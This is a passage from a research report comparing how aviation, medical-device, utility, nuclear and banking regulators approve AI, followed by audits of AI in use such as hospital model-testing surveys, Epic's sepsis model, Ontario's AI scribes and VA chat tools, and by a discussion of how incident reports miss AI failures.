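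In place of the broken chain, EASA requires "learning assurance", which is evidence that the maker found and corrected errors in the data and the training. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's guidance, the maker must document where the data came from and show that they represent the conditions in which the system will work. The maker then tests the network on separate data, estimates how much worse it could perform on new inputs, and checks that it stays stable under small disturbances. At first, EASA will accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and it will not accept any at levels A or B.

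The FAA's best-known trial is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends cruising altitudes, using a small neural network in place of a slower calculation. The function is only level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating limits, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an "issue paper" on how that evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. But an issue paper applies to only one project. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and turning recurring subjects into stable policy.

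The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A maker can retrain a learned system on new flight data, but each version must go through safety assurance before release. The agency has no method for assuring learning AI and treats the subject as research. In 2024 it thought agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might take three to five years.

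Both regulators take part in a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which is writing an equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning. The draft excludes AI that learns in service and limits use to level C and below. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and a target of June 2026. That date has passed, and in October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee stopped at level C because the technology is new, but the arithmetic also supports this limit, since testing alone can't rule out the failures that correspond to levels A and B.

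The FAA's deeper objection is that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and includes too little on evaluating the finished one. Feakins and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint about frontier safety cases, which they think depend too much on tests of the finished model. Both complaints can be right, because each field has made the most progress on the work it already knew how to do, which was overseeing development in aviation and testing finished models in frontier AI.

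Manufacturers mostly want to keep any new regulatory burden small. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that AI should meet the same safety requirements as conventional equipment doing the same job, and that regulators should judge its role in the whole system instead of regulating the model. This approach is reasonable for a tool that recommends altitudes, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose role in the system may change with each instruction.

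Aviation has no finished standard for frontier developers to borrow, but it does have a sensible order of work. The approach is to start with advisory functions, freeze the model before approval, and keep AI out of the most dangerous jobs until someone knows how to assess them.

### How delegated approval failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS used no neural network and did roughly what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. Tracing every line of code back to them would not have revealed that a single sensor could trigger the system repeatedly.

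A check on the requirements themselves should have caught this, but the FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to grant approvals on its behalf, because the agency has never had enough specialists to examine every part. Boeing changed MCAS during development to work at low speeds and move the tail much further, and the FAA officials responsible did not fully understand the new version.

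Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within four seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Congress later required manufacturers to disclose such systems to the FAA, and required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf.

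Frontier AI regulators would find it hard to avoid delegating some testing to developers, because the people who best understand a model mostly work for the company that built it. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that company staff who test on a regulator's behalf should be required to report bad results, and that the regulator needs enough expertise of its own to question the company's assumptions. It also suggests that the company should have to tell the regulator about any change that makes an approved system more powerful.

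### How the FDA clears medical AI

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. It may use different technology if this raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the maker's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the existing one. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review and then serve as the comparison for later devices. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

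In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, through De Novo review. Two years later it cleared a competitor, EyeArt, by comparison with IDx-DR. Under this approach, the second maker does not have to argue again that software may do the job at all. But small differences can add up along a chain of comparisons until the latest device has little in common with the first. The strength of the clinical evidence also varies widely among cleared devices.

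A maker normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which suits a hip implant better than a model its maker wants to retrain every few months. Since 2022 the law has therefore allowed predetermined change control plans. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker expects to make;
- the method for developing and testing each one, with the results it must achieve;
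- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again. For example, it could retrain a model on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if sensitivity stayed above an agreed figure. Of all the rules here, this is probably the most useful precedent for products that change quickly, because the regulator approves the test in advance instead of approving each version. But it works only for changes the maker can foresee. A company that builds a device on another firm's language model can't describe what that firm will release next year.

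### Which hospital software escapes device rules

Much of the AI in a hospital never goes through any of this. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, took several kinds of software out of the FDA's device rules, including software for billing, scheduling and most record-keeping. Decision support for health professionals is also exempt if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from instruments;
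- it displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general material such as guidelines;
- it offers recommendations to a health professional, and not directly to a patient;
- the professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a neural network to meet. A drug-interaction warning that cites its source meets it easily, but a risk score from a model that nobody can explain may not. In 2022 the FDA published guidance that treated many time-critical alerts, such as those for sepsis, as devices. In January 2026 it revised the guidance and relaxed its position on some software that gives a single recommendation.

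General-purpose chatbots fall outside medical device review because US law defines a device by its intended use, and a developer that sells a model for writing and research has not offered it for diagnosis. Clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs who wrote notes with chat tools were therefore using products that no medical regulator had reviewed. The same model could count as a device if it were part of a diagnostic product.

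FDA clearance also does not require a hospital to test a device on its own patients. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance in September 2025 that recommends local validation and monitoring, but it is voluntary, which supports the late-importer view.

### The FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI

In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should regulate medical devices that contain generative AI. These devices' outputs vary, and users can ask them about almost anything, so a fixed set of test cases covers less of what they do. The paper does not change policy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that it also leaves open whether current law would permit its ideas.

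The agency suggests rating each function by how independently it acts and by the consequence of relying on it when it is wrong. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first scale as running from plain information, through information that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. A tool that explains a diagnosis to a doctor would score low on this scale, and one that prescribes medicine by itself would score at the top. Functions that patients use directly might need stronger controls, because patients are less likely to notice a mistake.

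The FDA proposes to assess the competency of generative AI medical devices before approval, an idea that Knobbe Martens traces to the assessment of humans. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* lists two components, benchmark tests outside the clinic and then clinical confirmation. Nobody tests a newly qualified doctor on every possible patient, and examiners can assume that a doctor who handles difficult cases well will also handle easy ones. Language models sometimes fail at tasks that look easier than those they pass, so a benchmark for them has to include plenty of ordinary cases.

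Perhaps the most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering this trade. Longer testing before release might delay a helpful device without finding the failures that appear only in use. But small hospitals often have nobody to do the monitoring, so the trade seems much safer if the maker has to collect and check the results itself.

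*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) includes agents and "foundation model device master files" among the subjects of its 26 questions. A master file lets a supplier send the FDA confidential information that its customers can cite without seeing, and suppliers of materials already use them. If frontier developers did the same, the FDA could examine evidence about a model once and use it for every device built on that model. This would be one of the few ways for a sector regulator to get evidence directly from a frontier developer, though a file about one version of a model would be of little use in assessing its replacement.

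Comments on the FDA's paper closed on 19 October. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments. The FDA has not turned the paper into draft guidance, so for now generative devices go through the ordinary routes.

### Whether AI may act in power, nuclear and water systems

Utility rules rarely mention AI. Most assign responsibility to people and limit what automatic equipment may do, and those limits also apply to AI systems.

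The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid. These standards require certified operators in the main control rooms and give them the authority to act. A utility can use a model to forecast demand or suggest a switching plan without asking NERC to approve the model, because the operator remains responsible for the decision. The cybersecurity standards do require a test before a software change goes live on the most important control systems. But that test checks whether the security controls still work, so a model that forecasts demand badly could still pass.

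Systems that act automatically face a stricter rule. A "remedial action scheme" detects certain grid conditions and responds automatically, for example by disconnecting a generator when a line fails. A regional reliability coordinator reviews the design before the owner switches the scheme on, and again if the owner changes how it functions. Planners re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. This is a good model for approving software that acts, but the definition covers responses to predetermined conditions, so it would fit badly for an AI agent that worked out for itself which conditions called for action.

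A long-standing US rule lets nuclear operators make some changes without the regulator's prior approval if they first show that the change would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction, and would create no new type of accident. A document search tool falls well within that limit, while software that could shut down a reactor, or prevent a shutdown, needs far more evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI plan for 2023 to 2027 sets out levels of autonomy, from AI that offers insight to AI that operates without people, and the commission expects to examine the higher levels more closely. In 2024 the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published principles for judging an AI system on two scales, how far it acts by itself and how much harm its failure could do, and the FDA arrived at nearly the same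 two.

Emergency shutdown software is also easier to test than flight software, because it acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers can measure how often it fails per demand (each time it is needed). Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies in a row without a failure, which a test rig can run. The same approach could suit an AI safeguard with one narrow job, such as blocking an agent's access to a valve, if the simulated demands resembled real ones.

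American water rules focus on water quality and operator qualifications. Federal law requires larger systems to assess their risks, including risks to electronic controls, but it sets up no process for approving AI. States review the design of treatment plants. A group of states around the Great Lakes and the upper Mississippi has shared standards that allow some plants to run unattended, as long as major alarms shut the plant down automatically and staff can operate everything by hand. AI may therefore act in such a plant, within limits that conventional equipment enforces.

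The most direct advice on generative AI in these systems is voluntary. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several other countries warned utilities against letting large language models make safety decisions for industrial equipment. The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. It classes AI safety components in electricity, gas and water supply as high-risk and requires risk management, logs and human oversight, though providers generally assess their own compliance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements to December 2027 at the latest.

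### Independent validation in banks

Banks test their models in a way that hospitals and utilities mostly don't have to. SR 11-7, guidance issued by US supervisors in 2011, told banks to have models validated by people who neither built nor use them and who have the standing to demand changes. Validators examine a model's theory and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep checking while it is in use. The guidance also covers models bought from vendors. Supervisors have begun to relax these expectations. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told community banks that it does not require them to validate every model each year. Validators are the bank's own employees or contractors, so this is weaker than independent investigation, but it makes the deployer, who knows what the model is for, responsible for testing it.

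### The rules side by side

| System | What the test examines | Who tests | Against what | When the model or software changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional aircraft software | Requirements, code, tests and the links between them | Maker; regulator or its delegates review | Written requirements, with rigour set by the danger of failure | Maker analyses the change and repeats the affected checks |
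| Trained network in an aircraft | Data, training and performance within stated operating limits | Maker; FAA or EASA reviews | Criteria agreed for each project, until a standard exists | Each new version goes through assurance |
| AI device on the 510(k) route | Performance in its intended use | Maker; FDA reviews | A similar device already on sale | New clearance for significant changes, unless an agreed plan covers them |
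| Exempt hospital software and general chatbots | Whatever the hospital chooses | Hospital, if anyone | The hospital's own criteria | No FDA review |
| Automatic grid scheme | Design and effect on the grid | Owner; reliability coordinator reviews | NERC standards | New review if its function changes |
| Nuclear safety software | Design, reliability and effect on accident risks | Operator and supplier; nuclear regulator reviews | The plant's licence and safety analysis | Operator assesses the change; larger ones need prior approval |
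| Unattended water treatment (Great Lakes standards) | Alarms, automatic shutdown and manual control | Utility; state reviews the design | Shared state design standards | Depends on the state |
| Bank model | Theory, data and results | Staff or contractors independent of the builders | The bank's intended use | Bank validates significant changes |

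## What audits of AI already in use have found

Hospitals decide whether to test an AI device on their own patients after the FDA has cleared it, or when the FDA has no authority over it. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals using predictive models said they had checked most or all of them for accuracy. Among independent hospitals, which have been slower to adopt such models, the share saying so was 41%. Public auditors who examined AI note-taking tools and chatbots found that health authorities had skipped tests or approved products that did badly in them.

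### How many hospitals test their predictive models

The best national figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a brief from ONC, the federal office that coordinates health information technology. It uses the American Hospital Association's yearly survey, which 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals answered in 2024. Predictive AI here means a model that classifies patients or gives them a risk score, such as their chance of readmission, and shows the result in the hospital's records system. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used it, up from 66% in 2023.

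The survey asked these hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. They could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". A check for bias tests whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients.

| Check | At least a few models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Did not know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
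| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% | Not asked | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they had checked none of their models for accuracy, and nearly all the others outside the 82% did not know. The survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models, the hospital probably has no routine for acting on the results.

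A *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong and colleagues used the 2023 round of the same survey, and its results seem much worse. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

Most of the difference comes from what each source counts. ONC's 82% would include a hospital that tested only one of its twenty models. The *Health Affairs* figures appear to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, because ONC's 2023 figures on that stricter count are almost the same, at 63% and 44%. The study concluded that fewer than half of hospitals "systematically evaluated" their models for bias (quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 2025), which also fits the stricter count.

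Like for like, evaluation for accuracy rose eight points in a year and evaluation for bias rose 13, both less than the 21-point gap between the 61% and the 82%. In an interview for Tradeoffs' *Lots of Hospitals Using AI, Few Testing for Bias* (2025), Nong said that new federal transparency rules were encouraging hospitals and vendors to evaluate their AI for bias. One of these rules requires records vendors to tell customers how they validated their models. It took effect in January 2025, after the 2024 survey had closed, so it can explain the rise only if hospitals and vendors acted early.

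Both sets of figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. MedTech Dive notes the study's warning that hospitals may have overstated how much they evaluate. The survey also had no questions about what the test was, when it took place or whether the result changed anything. Practice varies a lot even at the best-equipped hospitals. When Nong interviewed 13 academic medical centres, some had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, while at others one person decided what to use.

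Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models used to predict inpatient risks than models used for billing. Yet billing was the fastest-growing use, rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI between 2023 and 2024, while scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Nong does not think the findings point to major clinical risks, because hospitals have quality and legal teams overseeing clinical care. She worries more about models that predict which patients will miss appointments. A clinic may double-book those patients, who then get five minutes with the doctor and may stop coming.

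### Whether later adopters test less

Differences between hospitals are the best available test of the late-importer view, because the slower groups face the same regulators and do the same work as the faster ones. The brief's appendix does not specify what share of models its evaluation figures cover, but they match the count for most or all models.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Use predictive AI | Of users, check accuracy | Check for bias | Check after launch |
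|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

In each pair, the group that uses less AI also tests less of what it uses. The gap between system and independent hospitals also widened from 2023 to 2024, as the share checking accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independents. Nong attributes these differences to money and expertise. In *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), she says better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer ones buy "off the shelf".

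Among independent hospitals, 37% use predictive models, and 59% of those do not check most of their models for accuracy, so about 22% of all independent hospitals use mostly unchecked models. The same calculation gives about 21% for system hospitals (86% × 24%). The shares are similar because independent hospitals that adopt AI are much less likely to test it, but far fewer of them adopt it. Nong says poorer hospitals have "two bad choices": they can use tools they cannot validate, or avoid AI and lose its benefits. If they all chose to use the tools, the share of hospitals with mostly unchecked models would grow quickly.

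This is only suggestive evidence for the late-importer view, because the survey does not record when each hospital started. An independent hospital that has run a readmission model for ten years counts the same as one that bought its first model last month. The late-importer view is also about what slow hospitals do when they adopt, and 63% of independents had not adopted yet.

Independence itself may also matter less than other characteristics that independent hospitals tend to share. Everson and colleagues found that 69% of independent hospitals had no plans to start using generative AI within a year or didn't know, compared with 32% of system hospitals. After they adjusted for records vendor, experience with predictive models and other characteristics, the gap shrank to about two percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody has published the same calculation for testing,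 but it might show that independent hospitals test less mainly because of the software they use.

The figures for system hospitals may also be too high. Hospitals could count tests on data from the "hospital or health system", so a chain could test a model on patients in one city and count its rural hospitals as covered. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported testing for accuracy, 83% for bias, and 81% reported checks after launch. These figures might be so similar because a few head offices answered for many hospitals.

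Researchers could test this better by following the hospitals that first used predictive AI in 2025 or 2026 and asking what each one checked in its first year of use. The survey runs every year, so they could do this for hospitals that keep responding.

### What outside researchers found in two Epic models

A survey can show that hospitals tested their models, but not how well the models performed. The best-known test of a model already in wide use is the external validation of Epic's sepsis model, published in 2021. University of Michigan researchers ran it on records of about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives the model's AUROC as 0.63, on a measure where 0.5 is chance, which was far below what Epic had advertised. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

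A later Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), helps explain how a model could perform well in its maker's tests and poorly in outsiders' tests. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

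The 0.63 and the 67% do not apply to the redesigned version, which can be tuned to each hospital. Tuning also makes results from one hospital harder to apply to another, because the model differs somewhat between them. The episode is still good evidence about how hospitals buy AI, since hundreds of them were using the model before a large independent test appeared.

Vendor models sometimes pass such tests. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit of two models, one from Epic and one from Stanford, that identify patients who may need to discuss end-of-life care. The auditors compared the models' output with clinicians' own judgements of the patients' cases. In every setting, the clinicians would also have picked at least 76% of the patients a model flagged, and they considered this the most important measure. But Epic's model tended to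 miss more of the Hispanic or Latino men whose records listed their race as "Other", which a hospital would not have noticed from the average alone.

### Public evidence on 1,357 cleared devices

Regulators clear many AI devices for hospital use because they are similar to an earlier product, so trials on patients are often optional. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted the devices that had such trials anyway. For every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, they collected the trial registrations linked from the FDA's pages and searched the medical literature for published results.

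| Evidence they could find | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcomes as the main measure | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes here include death, serious illness, readmission and quality of life. Most of the 34 trials measured something else, usually diagnostic accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

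The paper's title slightly overstates what its method can show. A hospital might run a trial years after clearance without the FDA's page linking to it, and an automated search by product name could miss the publication. The researchers traced three, but the true number may be higher. The share is unlikely to be much higher, because *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices cleared by 2023 and found randomised trials for six.

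It's also debatable how many of these devices need an outcome trial. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber can reasonably be judged on whether it measures correctly. But a tool that decides which patients a doctor sees first could be accurate and still help nobody if the doctor would have seen the same patients first anyway. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that missing publications do not prove poor oversight, since the FDA also has monitoring that the public can't see, but they object that a hospital choosing between products can't see it either. They also cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

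A project announced in November 2026 could supply some of the missing evidence. ECRI, an American nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports this from a conference talk by ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker. He gave no timetable, contract value or names, and ECRI is still looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI and has begun to receive them.

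Schabacker also questioned the usual safeguard of having a clinician check the AI's work. Even if a hospital requires a radiologist to look at every X-ray the software has read, the radiologist may only glance at it, and the hospital won't know how often radiologists catch the software's serious mistakes. It could find out by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the radiologists notice.

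If the plan works, it would give hospitals something close to shared local validation. But the hospitals that volunteer will probably be those with staff to spare, and their results may not hold for a small rural hospital. The plan is also limited to medical devices, so it would not cover general chatbots and exempt software, which fall outside device rules.

### AI note-taking in Ontario

Newer tools have spread faster than evidence about them has accumulated. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 73% used AI to draft notes from recorded appointments. Their study covers who uses these tools and who made them, but not whether anybody tested them.

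A public auditor in Canada has examined how one government tested AI note-takers, or scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) looked at how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of 20 approved vendors for doctors and clinics. The agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of a consultation. Vendors ran them through their own software and sent back the notes, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings. Among the 20 products that won approval:

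- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed;
- nine made things up, such as a blood test or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned;
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, and six did so in both.

The test may even have been easy for the products, because the evaluators did not watch vendors produce the notes. Vendors could have run each recording several times and sent the best result, although they had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

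These errors hardly affected the outcome because accuracy was worth only 20 of 530 points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any one criterion. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, bias controls and system security and still earned up to 437 points. Eleven of the 20 vendors had also supplied no outside security audit or certificate.

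The audit drew two main objections. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, stressed that the errors arose in testing, not in real appointments. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), said that the products dated from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that every serious user expects clinicians to review the notes.

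Both are right about the test's limits. Two recordings per product reveal little about error rates in a clinic, and 12 products getting a drug wrong does not mean that 60% of notes contain such an error. But the objections do not answer the auditor's criticism of the purchasing, which is that the agency had these results and approved the products anyway. The review Falk relies on was also optional in practice, because official guidelines told doctors to check the notes but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. *If AI scribes were the test run*, a Healthy Debate article by doctors who use scribes, treats the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims as the most important finding.

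Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to require evidence of bias testing, but refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight. The case complicates the late-importer view, in which a lack of money and specialists is mostly to blame. This buyer had medical evaluators who found the errors, but it had no rule for rejecting a product whose results were bad enough.

The same audit used network records to measure unapproved AI use among the province's civil servants. From April to August 2025, the one approved generative AI site, Microsoft Copilot Chat, accounted for 6% of staff's use of popular generative AI sites. Staff visited 400 AI websites in all, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them unsafe. The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk sites and that about 23,000 staff now use Copilot each month, but the auditor has not yet verified this. Network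 records avoid the main weakness of surveys, which is that people may not admit to using a forbidden tool. A hospital or utility could run the same check on its network, though it would miss staff who use their phones.

### Chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) reviewed the department's two chat tools but could not measure how widely clinicians used them, because the department had no way of counting this. VA OIG relied instead on interviews with leaders, internal documents and 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. It classed 79 of the prompts as clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. One of the department's online forums about the tools had almost 11,000 active users in 90 days.

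The inspectors did not check any notes for errors, so their review shows that safeguards were missing, but not that patients were harmed. To illustrate the risk, they cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which about 1.5% of sentences contained something invented. Of those inventions, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected, or roughly one serious invention per 150 sentences. The VA had not measured the rate for its own tools, which could be higher or lower.

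The VA had chosen this arrangement deliberately. Federal policy required agencies to cut bureaucratic obstacles to AI, and one leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice meant to individual clinicians. The policy also required safeguards in proportion to the risk, and the inspectors thought the department had neglected this requirement. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. Colleagues evaluated their prompts beforehand, and the inspectors compared the output with the originals afterwards, which is roughly what they wanted for clinical use.

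In response to an early warning from the inspectors in January 2026, the department gave its patient safety centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI. The centre did not have a seat when the department introduced the tools. The department also promised guidance on testing and monitoring chat tools in clinical work, with a target date of April 2027. By then, clinicians will have used the tools for well over a year since the review began.

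### Utilities, airlines and air traffic control

None of these audits tested an AI system at a power company, a waterworks, an airline or an air traffic control centre. The researchers who interviewed managers at Australian infrastructure operators did not examine any model's performance either. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2024 on the AI risk assessments that agencies had written for critical infrastructure, including energy, water and transport. All the assessments identified uses of AI, but none measured both how likely a failure was and how much harm it could do. The report covers government planning, so it does not show how well any utility tests the AI it uses.

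An outsider can't tell why a sector lacks published audits without asking. Perhaps nobody has checked, or the sector uses AI only where mistakes do little harm, so there is little to audit. It may also test carefully and keep the results to itself. Airlines share much of their safety data under promises of confidentiality, and US rules restrict the release of detailed information about the grid because attackers could use it.

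Healthcare also has an unusual number of people with a reason to publish. University hospitals employ researchers whose careers depend on papers, and the federal government pays for a survey of hospitals' technology. An engineer at a utility who notices that a demand forecast has started to drift will probably tell a manager and the vendor without publishing the finding. The long list of unflattering findings about hospitals may exist only because more people have looked, so it is poor evidence that hospitals test less than utilities or airlines do.

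Regulators could narrow the gap at little expense by asking utilities and airlines what share of their models they have tested on their own data, the same question used in the hospital survey. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general already audits the FAA and could review its AI tools for air traffic control much as the VA's inspectors did.

### The audits side by side

| Auditor | System | Method | Finding | Consequence |
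|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONC | Predictive models in US hospitals, 2024 | Survey, 51% response | 71% of users checked most or all models for accuracy, 57% for bias | None for individual hospitals |
| Nong and colleagues | Predictive models in US hospitals, 2023 | Earlier round of the same survey | 61% checked accuracy, 44% bias | Call for help for poorer hospitals |
| University of Michigan researchers | Epic's original sepsis model | Comparison with about 38,000 past hospital stays | Missed 67% of sepsis cases | Epic later redesigned the model |
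| *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* | Two end-of-life care models | Comparison with clinicians' judgements | At least 76% of flagged patients were correct; Epic's model was weaker for one group | Evidence for choosing between the models |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices | Search of trial registry and publications | Three had trials of patient outcomes | Proposals for stricter evidence |
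| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 approved AI scribes | Review of the purchasing tests | 12 recorded the wrong drug; accuracy was 4% of the score | Minimum scores in future purchases |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Civil servants' use of AI websites | Network records | The approved tool had 6% of use | Ministry says it blocked high-risk sites |
| VA OIG | Two general chat tools in clinical use | Interviews, documents and 135 shared prompts | No testing before clinical use | Guidance due by April 2027 |
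| Government Accountability Office | AI risk assessments for US infrastructure | Review of agencies' documents | None measured both likelihood and harm | Recommendation to improve the guidance |
| Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | Staff chatbots at 27 Australian operators | Interviews with 32 managers | Unapproved use at all but one | None reported |

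## Do incident reports in these sectors reveal AI failures?

Incident reports in aviation, healthcare and utilities mostly don't reveal AI failures. The three sectors together collect millions of reports, but few of their forms have a place to record that AI was involved, and there seems to be no official count of AI-related reports in any of the three. For airlines and utilities, incident reports are still the most likely place to find AI failures, because most published audits of AI in use come from healthcare.

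### How errors drop out before anyone counts them

Suppose the AI systems in a sector make 1,000 dangerous errors in a year. Staff notice half of them, or 500. Someone traces a third of those, about 167, to the AI rather than to a tired colleague or a bad sensor. Someone reports a fifth of those, so the regulator receives about 33 reports.

Reports = errors × share noticed × share traced × share reported

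1,000 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/5 ≈ 33

These fractions are invented, but because they multiply, perfecting any single step helps only so much:

| Change | Reports received |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Staff notice every error | 67 |
| Someone traces every noticed error to the AI | 100 |
| Someone reports every traced error | 167 |

Even with full compliance, a reporting law would miss 833 of the 1,000 errors. A rise in reports can also be a good sign. If better training doubled the share of errors that staff traced to the AI, reports would double with no change in the AI's performance.

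If nobody traces an error to the AI, someone may still report it to the regulator as a wrong reading or a pilot's mistake. The report will then be in the archive, but a search for AI will not find it.

### A pilot's report to NASA

FAA Safety Briefing (2010) gives the example of a pilot who, taxiing in the dark, rolled about ten feet past a faded hold line, the marking where an aircraft must stop before a runway. A report about this to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) would go through five steps:

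1. The pilot describes the event on NASA's form, online or by post. Controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have their own versions. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
2. Two NASA analysts screen the report. If they see an urgent hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the pilot to clear up details, and adds the answers to the record.
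4. NASA makes the report anonymous and returns the strip, as Boldmethod, a website for pilots, describes.
5. The edited account may go into a public database. NASA also publishes lessons in a newsletter and in studies of particular hazards.

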